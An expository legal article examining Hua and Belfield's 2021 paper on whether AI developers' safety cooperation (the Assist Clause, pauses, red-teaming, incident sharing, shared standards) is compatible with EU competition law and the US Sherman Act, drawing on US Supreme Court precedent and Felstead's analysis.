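# Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield on AI safety cooperation, and what the US Sherman Act says about it

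## What the 2021 article says about US law

*AI & Antitrust* (2021), by Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield, examines whether companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) can cooperate on safety without breaking competition law, which Americans call antitrust law. It appeared in the Yale Journal of Law & Technology, but Hua and Belfield state on page 420 that they cover European Union law, with some references to UK law. They write about a paragraph on US law, spread over three places in some 125 pages, and cite no US court decision.

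Belfield was a researcher and project manager at the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), and Hua was an affiliate there. Hua was also an antitrust attorney at British Telecom Group and had earlier practiced in the London office of the law firm Cleary Gottlieb. According to her CSER profile, she has acted for clients before the European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, and before other regulators.

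Hua and Belfield start with the race to build advanced AI. The first company to build a far more powerful system may gain extreme wealth and influence, which gives every contender a reason to spend less time on safety. Developers could ease this pressure by cooperating, for example by using common tests, sharing accident reports or, in the extreme case, promising to stop racing. Here, a safety agreement means any such understanding among developers to reduce risk. Competition law exists to protect rivalry, which tends to bring lower prices, better products and faster innovation, so enforcers distrust promises between rivals to compete less. Hua and Belfield argue that careful structuring can remove most of the conflict between safety agreements and competition law. They assume that both competition law and AI cooperation are worth having, and do not address whether competition law on balance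 helps or hinders the governance of AI.

### The three passages on the Sherman Act

In the first passage, on page 420, Hua and Belfield call Article 101(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union the counterpart of Section 1 of the Sherman Act. Article 101(1) prohibits agreements between companies that have as their object or effect the restriction of competition within the EU. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a US statute of 1890, outlaws contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade. Both provisions apply only where independent parties act together, and an informal understanding can be enough for either. The comparison is correct about what the provisions are for, but it does not determine how a court would judge a given agreement.

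One page later, Hua and Belfield write that cooperation that causes concern in the EU is "likely to raise similar concerns in the US or beyond." They offer little support for this. They observe that European technology cases have influenced investigations elsewhere, and their footnote gives examples from South Korea, Russia, Brazil and Turkey, where regulators pursued Microsoft or Google after the EU had done so. None of the examples is American, and all of them concern the conduct of one dominant company rather than an agreement among rivals. Hua and Belfield predict only "concerns" and do not establish that a US court would hold any particular safety agreement illegal.

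The third passage, on pages 442 and 443, is the longest at four sentences, and it has no footnote. It needs some EU law first. An agreement that falls under Article 101(1) can still be lawful under Article 101(3) if the companies prove four things:

- the agreement improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress;
- consumers receive a fair share of the benefit;
- every restriction in the agreement is indispensable to that benefit;
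- the agreement does not allow the companies to eliminate competition in a substantial part of the market.

Hua and Belfield liken this exemption to the rule of reason, the test by which US courts weigh an agreement's harms to competition against its benefits. They add that some agreements among competitors are per se illegal, meaning that courts find that they violate Section 1 based on their type alone, without examining their effects or justification. These include price fixing, the allocation of markets or customers, and output restrictions. An output restriction, in the broad sense that matters for AI, is an agreement among competitors to produce, release or develop less, or later, than each would alone.

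EU law has a category that looks similar to per se illegality. A restriction by object is an agreement that EU law treats as harmful by nature, so an enforcer need not prove its effects. Hua and Belfield's examples include price fixing, limits on output or sales, payments to rivals to delay a competing product, and exchanges of information that reduce uncertainty about what rivals will do. They compare Article 101(3) with the rule of reason, but they do not equate restrictions by object with per se illegal agreements or sort any form of AI cooperation into the US categories. They also note that a restriction by object can in theory qualify for exemption, although it rarely does in practice. A per se illegal agreement has no equivalent exemption.

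### The fourteen forms of cooperation

Most of the article applies Article 101 to fourteen proposals from AI governance research. The first two in the table below are for a later period, when AI might transform the economy as deeply as the industrial revolution did. Companies could start on the other twelve immediately. The concerns and suggested mitigations are Hua and Belfield's and relate only to EU law.

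| Form of cooperation | Concern under EU law | Suggested mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| Assist Clause: a pledge to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-minded project close to building artificial general intelligence | Joint adoption, or later performance, may be an agreement not to compete | Adopt it alone; do not urge rivals to follow; assist in ways that keep up overall output and innovation |
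| Windfall Clause: a pledge to give away part of any profits above a very high threshold | A side deal among rivals to sign may discourage sales or output | Avoid the side deal; design the levy so that growth still pays |
| Secure enclaves: protected hardware and software environments for running AI | A common standard among rivals may shut others out | Open process; access on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms |
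| Mutual monitoring: developers audit one another | Rivals learn commercially sensitive information | Use a third party; share the minimum |
| Red-teaming: staged attacks that look for weaknesses | Attackers and targets may reveal technical secrets | Confine the information to a separate team; share the minimum |
| Incident sharing: reports of what went wrong in safety testing | Recent incidents may reveal research plans | Publish the reports, or have a third party aggregate them |
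| Compute accounting: reports of the computing power behind major projects | The figures reveal a main cost | Have a third party aggregate and anonymize them |
| Heads-up: notice to rivals before publication or release | It reveals plans and gives rivals an opening to agree on a delay | Give recipients no power to restrict or delay; use an outside reviewer |
| Staff secondment: researchers work for a time at a rival | Sensitive information travels both ways | Strict contracts, training and separate teams, or staff from a third party |
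| Third-party auditing | The auditor may become a conduit between rivals | Keep the auditor independent; pass on only aggregated or anonymous data |
| Bias and safety bounties: rewards for reporting flaws | A rival that claims a bounty may disclose its own methods | Disclose only what the report requires |
| Standardized benchmarks | Rivals may lose access to the standard or to the process that sets it | Open process; access on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms |
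| Standardized audit trails: uniform logs of how a system operates | As for benchmarks | As for benchmarks |
| Publication and release norms | A norm that requires withholding may be an output restriction | Prefer voluntary guidance and expert advice |

Hua and Belfield discuss the Assist Clause at greatest length. It comes from the 2018 charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and would typically take effect when another project had a better-than-even chance of building artificial general intelligence within two years. OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Hua and Belfield find two points at which the clause could breach Article 101(1).

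Whether the prohibition applies depends partly on how companies adopt the pledge. It does not apply to a company that makes the pledge alone, because that company has not agreed with anyone. If several rivals announce the same pledge in response to one another, the European Commission may infer a common understanding, which breaches EU law even if nobody acts on the pledge. Hua and Belfield cite a 2016 shipping case in which the Commission took the preliminary view that carriers could breach the rule by publicly announcing future price increases, without any direct agreement or secret contact.

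The other is performance. A company that slows its own research, or moves its staff to safety work, stays outside the rule as long as it decides alone and does not arrange the timing or method with the leading project. Joint research with the leader is riskier. When the article appeared, EU law had a ready-made exemption for joint research, but if the partners already competed in existing technologies, it applied only up to a combined market share of 25 percent. A leader on the verge of such a breakthrough might well exceed that. The partners would then have to rely on Article 101(3), where the difficulty is proving that the race makes AI less safe, when competition law ordinarily assumes that competition gives consumers better and safer products.

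The companies would also have to leave viable competitors outside the arrangement. Hua and Belfield call this a catch-22 because the more rivals remain outside, the better the arrangement's legal position and the weaker its effect on the race. They advise companies to cooperate early, while the loss of competition is still small, and to move the assisting company's researchers into a related area such as safety instead of closing its program. They also suggest basing the case for exemption partly on cost savings, which are easier to prove than safety gains.

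Two of the nearer-term proposals, giving rivals a heads-up and setting publication norms, raise the same problem because they too can delay a release. A heads-up lets rivals point out dangers before a lab publishes a result or launches a product. If the labs then agree to a delay, the exchange may amount to an output restriction and so to a restriction by object. If they disagree, there is no agreement to restrict output, but sharing the research information may itself be a problem. Hua and Belfield prefer that an outside body review the material against criteria set in advance. They treat publication norms similarly. Voluntary guidance is normally lawful, but a norm that forbids release altogether may be a restriction by object, and they say companies should first consider releasing a redacted version or limiting release to a trusted circle.

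Other forms of cooperation pose little antitrust risk. The risk from the Windfall Clause is low because the companies agree to give money away, and a regulator would struggle to prove that expecting to do so had made them sell less. Independent auditors and open, voluntary standards also raise little difficulty. The thesis that structure can reconcile safety with competition law is strongest where the safety gain does not depend on weaker rivalry, and weakest for agreements meant to make rivals slow down. Hua and Belfield recommend specialist legal advice for late use of the Assist Clause.

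### Gaps and later changes

Besides court decisions, the article omits other parts of US law. Hua and Belfield discuss standards at length and name the US National Institute of Standards and Technology among the bodies that set them, but they test standards only against EU rules and do not discuss American precedent on industry standards or self-regulation. The sanctions they describe are also European: fines of up to 10 percent of worldwide turnover, orders to end the conduct, periodic penalties for disobedience, and damages claims in national courts. They do not mention treble damages, which let private plaintiffs recover three times their proven loss under US antitrust law. They note that legal uncertainty could by itself deter companies from cooperating, but they do not estimate the American risk. One footnote lists Lina Khan's *Amazon's Antitrust Paradox*, a well-known critique of US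 antitrust doctrine, as background literature, but they do not use it to support any argument about Section 1.

Parts of the EU analysis are also out of date. It relies heavily on the Commission's 2011 guidelines for agreements among competitors and on the 2010 exemption for joint research, which a footnote said would expire at the end of 2022 unless the Commission prolonged it. The exemption expired on 30 June 2023, according to the European Commission's *Block Exemptions*. A new regulation replaced it, with a two-year transition for agreements already in force, and the legal news service Mondaq reports that the new rules run until 30 June 2035. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the applicability of Article 101 of the Treaty* (2023) replaced the 2011 text. They include a chapter on agreements that pursue sustainability goals, but none on AI safety. Readers applying the article's advice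 in Europe should therefore check it against the current rules. These changes do not affect the three US passages, which do not rely on the replaced texts.

Hua's other writing does not include the missing US analysis. In the 2021 article, she and Belfield announced a companion piece on abuse of dominance, public procurement and state aid. Her earlier work on machine learning concerned autonomous weapons and international humanitarian law. In August 2022 she and Belfield published *Effective Enforceability of EU Competition Law Under Different AI Development Scenarios* on the legal site Verfassungsblog. The post was the forerunner of a 2023 paper, also on EU competition law.

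In the post, Hua and Belfield use six variables, such as the speed of development and the number of companies involved, to examine how well regulators could enforce competition law as AI advances. They expect rapid progress to weaken enforcement, because competitors may have left the market by the time a regulator imposes a fine several years later. They expect enforcement to be easier if computing power is the main bottleneck, since regulators can measure it and transfer it to a competitor more readily than talent or data. Overall, they judge that EU competition law would remain enforceable in many of the scenarios.

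## Would a safety agreement be illegal per se or judged by the rule of reason?

Hua and Belfield mention both US tests but do not say which would apply to any particular safety agreement. The choice of test often decides a case. If an agreement is per se illegal, a plaintiff need only prove that the companies made it. Under the rule of reason, the plaintiff must also prove that it harmed competition, which takes economic evidence and often years of litigation. The leading decisions concern other industries, so applying them to AI takes some inference.

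### The rule of reason and its variants

In *Ohio v. American Express Company* (2018), the U.S. Supreme Court set out three steps:

1. The plaintiff proves that the agreement has a substantial anticompetitive effect that harms consumers in the relevant market.
2. The defendant then shows a procompetitive reason for the agreement, such as a better product.
3. The plaintiff can still win by showing that the defendant could reasonably have achieved the same benefit with less harm to competition.

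The first step is usually the hardest. In American Express, several states challenged contract terms that stopped merchants from steering customers toward cards with lower fees. The states proved that merchants paid more, but they lost because the Court held that the market included both merchants and cardholders, and the states had not shown harm to the market as a whole.

The plaintiffs did better in *National Collegiate Athletic Association v. Alston* (2021), in which college athletes challenged limits on the education-related benefits that colleges could give them. The trial court found that the association (NCAA) had used its power as a buyer of athletes' labor to keep compensation artificially low, as the antitrust scholar Herbert Hovenkamp (2021) recounts. The NCAA replied that fans valued amateur sport, but the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the ruling against it because looser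 limits would also have preserved what fans valued. However, the Court did not require defendants to show that they had used the least restrictive means available.

Courts sometimes use a shortened version of the rule of reason, called the "quick look." They can skip detailed proof of harm if "an observer with even a rudimentary understanding of economics" could see it (*California Dental Association v. FTC*, 1999, quoted in Felstead's *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, 2025). Defendants may still offer a justification. In *California Dental*, the Court decided that a dental association's advertising rules needed more than a quick look because they might have protected patients from misleading claims. A quick look can also favor defendants. The NCAA asked for one in *Alston*, but the Court considered the dispute too complex for it, according to the law firm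 Alston & Bird (2021).

Under the ancillary-restraints doctrine, courts can apply the rule of reason to an agreement that would normally be illegal per se if it supports a larger, legitimate collaboration. Felstead cites *Polk Bros. v. Forest City Enterprises* (1985), in which two retailers had built adjoining stores and agreed not to sell certain competing products. The appeals court applied the rule of reason because the promise had helped bring about the joint project. Federal enforcers took a similar approach in their 2000 guidelines for restrictions "reasonably related" to a collaboration and "reasonably necessary" to its benefits. They withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, but the doctrine remains part of case law.

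EU law has a stricter counterpart, which Hua and Belfield discuss in connection with researchers who work for a time at a rival lab. The exchange of information must be directly related to a lawful collaboration, proportionate to it, and so necessary that the collaboration would be impossible, not merely harder, without it. An exchange that meets these conditions falls outside Article 101(1), with no weighing of harms and benefits. Neither doctrine would help a bare promise to slow down, because such a promise supports no larger project.

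### How the EU and US tests differ

Hua and Belfield compare the rule of reason with Article 101(3) alone. It is closer to Article 101 as a whole, because its first step, proof of harm, belongs to Article 101(1), and only its later steps resemble the exemption in Article 101(3). The two tests differ mainly in who has to prove what.

| Issue | Article 101 | Section 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to competition | The enforcer proves it, except for a restriction by object | The plaintiff proves it, except for a per se illegal agreement |
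| Benefit | The companies prove it with convincing evidence | The defendants show a procompetitive reason |
| Less harmful alternative | The companies prove that no realistic one exists | The plaintiff proves that a reasonable one exists |
| Competition that remains | The companies prove that they cannot eliminate competition in a substantial part of the market | No separate condition; it bears on whether the plaintiff can prove harm |
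| Defense for the most serious category | Possible in theory, rarely successful | None |

Once an enforcer has proved harm to competition, EU law is more demanding for the companies. A lab in Europe would need evidence that its agreement made AI safer, that no less restrictive agreement would have worked and that enough rivals remained. A lab in the United States might win without proving any safety gain, because the plaintiff must first prove harm to competition and could fail to do so. In Alston, the Supreme Court repeated an estimate by law professors that plaintiffs had failed at this step in nearly all rule-of-reason cases over the previous 45 years. US law is therefore probably more lenient toward loose cooperation, such as shared testing.

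US law may be harsher than EU law on a joint slowdown, because a per se illegal agreement has no defense, while EU law can exempt a restriction by object. The difference may be small in practice, since such exemptions are very rare.

Neither EU nor US competition law is well suited to counting the main benefit of AI safety, because if an agreement prevents a disaster, most of the people it protects may never have bought the product. Hua and Belfield explain that the test under Article 101(3) is the overall effect on consumers in the relevant market, in this case users of the AI systems. The rule of reason also starts from harm to consumers in the relevant market, and the Supreme Court has not settled how far benefits elsewhere can offset it. Labs would therefore have to argue largely that the agreement benefits their customers, even if their real concern was the public.

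### Can safety justify less competition?

An agreement to slow down limits what rivals produce, or when they produce it. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), a case about televised college football that Felstead quotes, the Supreme Court called restrictions on output "paradigmatic examples" of what the Sherman Act forbids.

The companies may not be able to defend their agreement by arguing that it promotes safety. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Court considered an ethics rule that barred engineers from competitive bidding. The society argued that bidding on price would lead to cheaper, worse engineering and endanger the public. The Court rejected this defense as a matter of law. It held that the rule of reason concerns an agreement's effect on competition, and that only Congress can decide that competition itself is too dangerous. The Court observed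 that cars, drugs, aircraft parts and countless other products can cause serious harm if defective, so an exception for dangerous products would amount to repealing the statute.

The argument for slowing an AI race is very similar. Commercial pressure leads rivals to cut corners, so the public is safer if they compete less. Under EU law, companies making this argument would face the problem of proof that Hua and Belfield describe. A US court that followed Professional Engineers could refuse to consider the evidence, however good it was.

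The Court reasoned the same way about quality of care in *FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986). Dentists had agreed not to send patients' X-rays to insurers, arguing that insurers who relied on X-rays alone might refuse to pay for necessary treatment. The Court held that the dentists could not withhold information from customers because they thought customers would use it badly. It also accepted a finding that there was no evidence of a risk to care. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides National Collegiate Athletic Association v. Alston*, the Court noted in *Alston* that it had consistently refused to exempt restraints merely because they serve "uniquely important social objectives."

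A safety agreement is not necessarily illegal per se. The Court judged the dentists under a shortened rule of reason and said it had been slow to condemn professional rules per se. But if an agreement's only benefit comes from weaker competition, the companies are likely to lose under either test. So for an agreement that only slows development, the choice of test may affect the cost of the lawsuit more than its outcome.

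Labs can make a serious case for the rule of reason. Courts apply the per se rule to restraints that they know well enough to condemn without a full inquiry, and they may hesitate to apply it to an agreement to pause when a model proves dangerous. Felstead cites Board of Regents for two reasons to hesitate, that judges may lack experience with an arrangement and that the product may not exist without some agreement among competitors. The opinion supports only the second. Football teams have to agree on rules before they can play, so the Court applied the rule of reason to the NCAA's limits on televised games, though it still struck them down. It expressly denied that it chose the rule of reason because judges lacked experience with such arrangements.

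Other decisions, including *Broadcast Music v. CBS* (1979), give weight to courts' inexperience. But in *Arizona v. Maricopa County Medical Society* (1982), the Court applied the per se rule to an agreement among doctors on maximum fees and rejected the argument that it knew too little about health care. A new industry is not exempt from the per se rule merely because it is new if the restraint is a familiar kind, such as an agreement among rivals to hold back a product.

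The labs' better argument is that safety is part of what customers buy. In Professional Engineers, the Supreme Court left room for ethical rules that promote competition. In Alston, the NCAA was allowed to argue that amateurism attracted fans, although it lost on the facts. AI labs could similarly argue that a safety agreement enlarges the market, because businesses will not adopt powerful models they do not trust and an accident at one lab would reduce demand for every lab's products. Labs could also cite the Court's warning in Alston that "mistaken condemnations" of legitimate arrangements deter useful cooperation, which the law firm Constantine Cannon discusses in *Supreme Court Slams NCAA's Procompetitive Rationale in Unanimous Ruling*.

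To win on the product-quality argument, the labs would need evidence of what customers want and an explanation of why each lab could not offer a safer product alone. The Supreme Court also wrote in Alston that a company cannot "relabel a restraint as a product feature and declare it immune," as quoted in Crowell & Moring's *NCAA v. Alston Signals Peril for the NCAA's Amateurism Defense*. The argument is therefore much stronger for common safety tests than for a delay without testing.

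### Felstead's classification

Nicholas Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, analyzes particular safety agreements under US law. He thinks most joint testing, incident sharing and joint development of models for safety research would probably survive under the rule of reason. He expects courts to find an agreement illegal per se if labs agree on a minimum price for their safest models, even to fund safety research, or agree that one lab will serve businesses while another serves consumers.

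Pauses are harder to classify. Felstead examines a scheme that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023. When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer stops work on it and on similar models. Other developers receive notice and pause too, and work resumes once the models meet agreed safety thresholds. The legal risk depends on what binds the labs:

- If labs pause voluntarily, under public pressure alone, there is little risk, because Section 1 requires an agreement.
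- If they sign a contract to pause, the risk is considerable, because a court could see it as an output restriction and apply the per se rule.
- If each lab contracts separately with the same auditor, and promises to pause when any lab's model fails, the promises may together work like an agreement among rivals. An independent auditor and objective tests would give the labs an arguable case for the rule of reason.
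- If a law or regulation requires the pause, compliance does not violate antitrust law.

Felstead (2026) writes in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that a coordinated pause could be the most useful safety measure available, but warns that it could easily count as an output restriction.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act guarantees that contracts to carry out joint research are judged by the rule of reason. Felstead thinks this would cover much shared safety testing. But the Act excludes agreements that restrict the marketing, distribution or provision of a product, so he concludes that it may not protect a pause.

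Felstead also applies Section 1 to the Assist Clause. If OpenAI only promised to stop competing, it could be acting alone. But it also promises to assist the leading project, on terms settled case by case, and that project would presumably have to consent. Putting the clause into practice could therefore create an agreement to restrict output. He leaves the result open because the clause does not define which projects qualify or when they are close enough to success.

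Hua and Belfield would prefer a company to carry out the pledge by moving researchers to safety work rather than dismissing them, because dismissals bring consumers no direct benefit. If both the pledge and the way it was carried out broke EU competition rules, the European Commission could treat them as one continuous infringement, which would probably lead to a larger fine and greater exposure to damages claims. Moving researchers to safety work might also help in a US court, but only under the rule of reason.

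### A six-month delay under both systems

Suppose three leading labs are each about to release a new model. They could agree to delay the releases for six months, give one another notice and a chance to object, or each decide alone after an outside review.

The agreed delay would probably be a restriction by object in the EU. Hua and Belfield cite a 2008 judgment in which the EU's highest court held that an agreement among beef processors to reduce capacity was such a restriction. To gain an exemption, the labs would have to show that the delay itself made the models safer and that closer monitoring or auditing would not have been enough. A simple delay pools no skills and saves no obvious costs, so the labs could not rely on ordinary economic benefits instead.

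The labs would also face the catch-22 that Hua and Belfield identify in the Assist Clause. If the three labs are the only ones at the frontier, the delay may work but is unlikely to qualify for exemption. The exemption becomes more plausible if several other labs are close behind, but those labs can then release first.

In the United States, leaving some rivals out of the agreement would make harm to competition harder to prove, but this would help only if a court applied the rule of reason, because an agreement can be per se illegal even if its members have little market power. A court would probably condemn the six-month delay, either per se or after a quick look, because the labs would be agreeing directly on when to release competing products. The labs would have a better chance if the delay was part of a joint testing project and lasted only as long as the tests required. The ancillary-restraints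 doctrine might then apply, and the labs could point to a benefit other than reduced competition.

Under the notice arrangement, each lab gives its competitors advance notice but formally remains free to release its model. In the EU, this may still be a restriction by object. Hua and Belfield advise labs that seek an exemption to argue that notice prevents criminals or terrorists from misusing a model. They consider the claim that notice builds trust between labs too speculative. Even the security argument may fail, because an outside body could review the model without informing competitors.

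A US plaintiff would find the notice arrangement harder to challenge. If objections do not bind anyone, the labs have agreed only to exchange information, which courts generally judge by the rule of reason. A veto would change that, because each lab would have given its rivals control over its output. Repeated delays after rivals objected could also be evidence of a tacit agreement, especially if each lab gave up sales it would otherwise have pursued.

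The outside review is the safest of the three. Under EU law, a lab that makes its own decision has no agreement to justify, although the reviewer must not pass one lab's plans to another. Hua and Belfield cite a Swiss consultancy that broke EU competition law by helping to run a chemicals cartel, though it sold no chemicals itself. Requiring the reviewer's approval before every release would bring back much of the risk, because it could work like a publication norm that forbids release.

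Under Section 1, the outside review resembles the voluntary pause that Felstead considers low-risk, as long as the labs do not promise each other that they will follow the reviewer's advice. Deciding together to use one reviewer could itself be an agreement, but it would not restrict output if every lab remained free to release. If each lab also promised to pause whenever a rival's model failed, the arrangement would become Felstead's mutual-auditor scheme, and the labs would have to rely on the reviewer's independence and objective tests to argue against per se treatment.

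## US precedent on industry standards, certification and shared safety information

Most of the cooperation that AI labs could begin now consists of common tests, outside audits and shared reports of failures, which are less drastic than a delay. Hua and Belfield give detailed advice on all three under EU law but cite no US precedent. American courts have dealt with safety codes and seals of approval for more than sixty years, so the advice can be checked against their decisions.

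### The EU advice

Hua and Belfield consider a standard safest if it is voluntary and competes with other voluntary standards, because it then probably falls outside Article 101(1). If much of the industry is likely to adopt a standard, companies must remain free to develop alternatives, all affected competitors must have a fair chance to take part, the process must be open and transparent, and outsiders must have access to the standard on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. A standard for audit trails would fail the access requirement if it worked only with one brand of auditing software when other brands performed equally well.

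Hua and Belfield applied these conditions to the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit with about 100 members, including leading Western technology companies, campaign groups and academic institutions. The partnership published its standards online, did not make them binding and invited public comment on drafts. But its members were so important that they expected even a non-binding standard to have a large effect on the market. They also found the process insufficiently transparent. The partnership held no formal vote and did not explain clearly how it used the comments. They advised it to publish its procedure. By comparison, the engineering association IEEE holds formal votes and lets anyone appeal a decision at any time.

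Hua and Belfield prefer monitoring by independent auditors to monitoring by rival labs. Exchanging information is riskier under EU law if the information is confidential, recent, specific to one company and drawn from a large part of the market. Useful monitoring would usually require information of this kind, since its purpose is to find out what the leading labs are doing now. The labs could argue that monitoring each other deserves an exemption because it improves safety. In a 1994 decision that Hua and Belfield cite, the European Commission counted driver safety among the benefits of a joint venture in car glass. But an exemption also requires that no less restrictive method would work, and using an outside auditor is usually a less restrictive method that would work.

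The labs may pay the auditor as long as it operates independently, and it should offer audits to every lab. If only a rival has the skills to do an audit, Hua and Belfield recommend contracts that restrict how the rival uses what it learns.

### Who controls the standard

In *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988), the Supreme Court observed that an agreement on a product standard is implicitly an agreement not to make, distribute or buy certain products. Most lower courts nevertheless judge standards by the rule of reason, because standards can help competition. The Court expected safety standards to do so when they are based on "the merits of objective expert judgments" and set through procedures that prevent members with a financial interest from biasing the result.

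The case arose from a vote on the National Electrical Code, which a private fire-safety association publishes and many state and local governments adopt as law. In 1980 the association's members voted on whether to approve plastic conduit, a tube that carries wires through walls, as an alternative to steel. Steel companies recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against approval. The companies spent more than $100,000 on these voters' expenses and directed them at the meeting by walkie-talkie and hand signals. The proposal failed by 394 votes to 390. A plastic-conduit manufacturer sued under Section 1, and a jury awarded it $3.8 million, before tripling, against the largest steel-conduit producer.

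The Supreme Court decided only whether the steel producer was immune because it was trying to influence legislation. US antitrust law generally allows competitors to lobby the government together, even for laws that would hurt their rivals. The Court held that this immunity did not cover packing a vote in a private association, and it left the detailed rules of liability for standard-setting to other cases.

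The case is a warning to AI labs because the jury found the steel producer liable even though it also found that the company had broken none of the association's rules and had acted partly from a genuine belief that plastic conduit was unsafe. That belief had some scientific basis, since burning conduit might give off toxic fumes. The Court held that obeying the association's rules was not enough to make the conduct lawful.

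Suppose labs with closed models packed a standards meeting with supporters to have open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, declared unsafe. A sincere fear of misuse would not protect the labs under the Sherman Act. They could safely make the same argument to Congress or present evidence to a standards body whose decision they did not control.

A standards body can also be liable for what its officials do. *American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc. v. Hydrolevel Corp.* (1982) concerned a boiler code that 46 states had adopted. The code required a device to cut off a boiler's fuel when the water ran low. McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for these devices for decades when Hydrolevel, a newer company, won an important customer with a version that included a time delay. A vice president of McDonnell & Miller was also vice chairman of the subcommittee that interpreted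 this part of the code. He and the subcommittee's chairman helped draft a letter asking whether the code allowed time delays, and the chairman then wrote the society's reply.

The reply, on the society's stationery, in effect declared Hydrolevel's product unsafe. McDonnell & Miller's sales staff told customers that the product did not meet the code. The society later told Hydrolevel that the code did not prohibit time delays, but customers continued to resist the product. Hydrolevel eventually sold its assets for salvage value.

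The Supreme Court held the society liable because the chairman had appeared to speak for it. The society was liable whether or not it had approved the scheme or stood to gain from it, and its nonprofit status was no defense. Three justices dissented, warning that treble damages could cripple an organization that answered 20,000 to 30,000 inquiries a year about the boiler code alone. The majority replied that only the society could take systematic steps to prevent such abuse. But it noted that nobody was challenging a good-faith interpretation with reasonable support in health or safety.

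AI standards bodies also rely on experts from the companies whose products they assess. If a lab employee decides whether a rival's model meets a safety benchmark, the body takes the same risk as the engineering society did. It could reduce the risk by requiring officials to disclose their interests and having someone with no stake in the market check each ruling.

### What happens to those left out

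An agreement on a standard carries more antitrust risk when companies also agree to penalize products that fail it. In *Radiant Burners, Inc. v. Peoples Gas Light & Coke Co.* (1961), a heater manufacturer sued a trade association that tested gas burners and gave a seal of approval to those that passed. The manufacturer alleged that competitors influenced the tests, that the association improperly refused it the seal, and that two gas distributors would not supply gas for its burners.

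In *Radiant Burners*, a lower court had dismissed the complaint. The Supreme Court reversed, as the federal government had urged, and allowed the lawsuit to continue without deciding whether the allegations were true. In a footnote to *Allied Tube*, the Court later cited the case for the point that joint efforts to enforce a private standard face stricter scrutiny than mere agreement on one.

Computing power is the equivalent of gas for an AI lab. If a lab's model failed an industry safety test and some customers independently decided not to use it, this would create little antitrust risk. If the leading labs and cloud companies agreed to deny computing power to every uncertified model, that would look much more like Radiant Burners.

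Courts are more lenient when a group only refuses to share its own benefits. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery & Printing* (1985), a buying cooperative of office-supply retailers expelled a member without a hearing. The Supreme Court declined to apply the per se rule automatically, because such cooperatives can lower costs. It required the expelled retailer to first show that the cooperative had market power or exclusive access to something essential for effective competition. The lack of a hearing did not by itself make the expulsion illegal per se. The Court was similarly cautious about condemning the dentists' advertising rules in *California Dental*.

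A consortium that shares safety-testing tools could therefore probably lawfully turn away a rival lab that was able to build or buy its own. The consortium's legal position would be weaker if it controlled the only certificate that governments or large customers accepted.

### Carmakers and pollution controls

Cooperation can also slow the spread of safety technology. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association, alleging that they had conspired since 1953 not to compete in developing and installing equipment to reduce air pollution from cars. The companies shared patents without charging royalties, which looked useful, but the government said they had also agreed to introduce new devices only on common dates. This would have prevented any carmaker from winning customers or pleasing regulators by being first, and removed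 the fear that a rival would get ahead.

The companies settled the same year without admitting wrongdoing, so no court ruled on the allegations. The settlement barred them from agreeing to delay pollution controls and limited their exchange of confidential technical information.

Hua and Belfield start from the concern that competition makes labs neglect safety. The carmakers' case is evidence, though untested at trial, that an agreement among competitors can also lead them to neglect it. If labs promised to share every safety technique and adopt it on the same day, each might have less reason to invest in the next one. A common minimum standard avoids much of this problem if every lab remains free to exceed it, and to do so before the others.

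### Incident reports, red-team results and computing budgets

US courts have no single rule for exchanges of information. In *United States v. Container Corporation of America* (1969), cardboard box makers gave one another their latest prices for particular customers on request. Although they had not agreed to charge any specific price, the Supreme Court found a violation of Section 1 because a few sellers dominated the market, the product was standardized and the exchange tended to stabilize prices.

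*United States v. United States Gypsum Co.* (1978) involved wallboard manufacturers who called competitors to check the prices they were offering. The Court said that such exchanges are not illegal per se and can even make a market more competitive. Their effect depends mainly on the industry's structure and the kind of information exchanged. Frontier AI has few leading companies, which increases the antitrust risk, but its products are less interchangeable than commodities such as cardboard boxes, and most safety information is not about price.

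Incident reports are usually the easiest kind of shared safety information to defend, because a published account of how a released model failed helps customers as well as competitors. Hua and Belfield also recommend publication, and see a private report as risky mainly when it reveals a lab's future research or technology. EU regulators generally treat information more than a year old as historic, but Hua and Belfield expect AI information to go out of date much faster, so a lab might be able to share some reports safely within months. A US court would probably also consider the information's age, because old information is less useful for predicting what a rival will do.

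Red-team results are more sensitive, especially for an unreleased model, because they may reveal what the model can do and when the lab expects to launch it. In 2025 OpenAI and its rival Anthropic each ran its own safety evaluations on the other's models, but Felstead points out that they tested only models that were already public. This limited what either could learn about the other's plans. Testing before release could find dangers earlier, but the testers would need to be separate from the staff who decide on products and prices. Hua and Belfield think this separation and minimal sharing could make the risk manageable even if rivals do the testing.

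Computing budgets are the closest to the prices in *Container*. They reveal one of a lab's main costs, and a future budget also indicates how large a model the lab plans to build. Even if a third party combines the figures, as Hua and Belfield recommend, the total may hide little when there are few labs. If only two labs report, each can subtract its own figure from the total to find the other's, and if three report, each can find the sum of the other two. Federal health-care guidance that the agencies withdrew in 2023 treated surveys as safer if each statistic combined data from at least five providers and no provider supplied more than a quarter of it. The frontier labs might be too few, or too unequal in size, to meet such a test.

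### What the federal statutes protect

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act also guarantees rule-of-reason treatment for exchanges of research information, which Felstead thinks would probably include technical benchmarks. The guarantee does not cover exchanges about costs, prices or marketing that the project does not reasonably require, so labs would have to show why a testing project needed information about their computing budgets.

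The Act also limits damages for partners who notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission within 90 days of signing a written agreement. A successful private plaintiff can then recover only its actual loss, plus interest and legal costs, instead of treble damages. This limit applies only to conduct described in the notice. Partners who win in court may recover their legal fees if the claim was frivolous or brought in bad faith.

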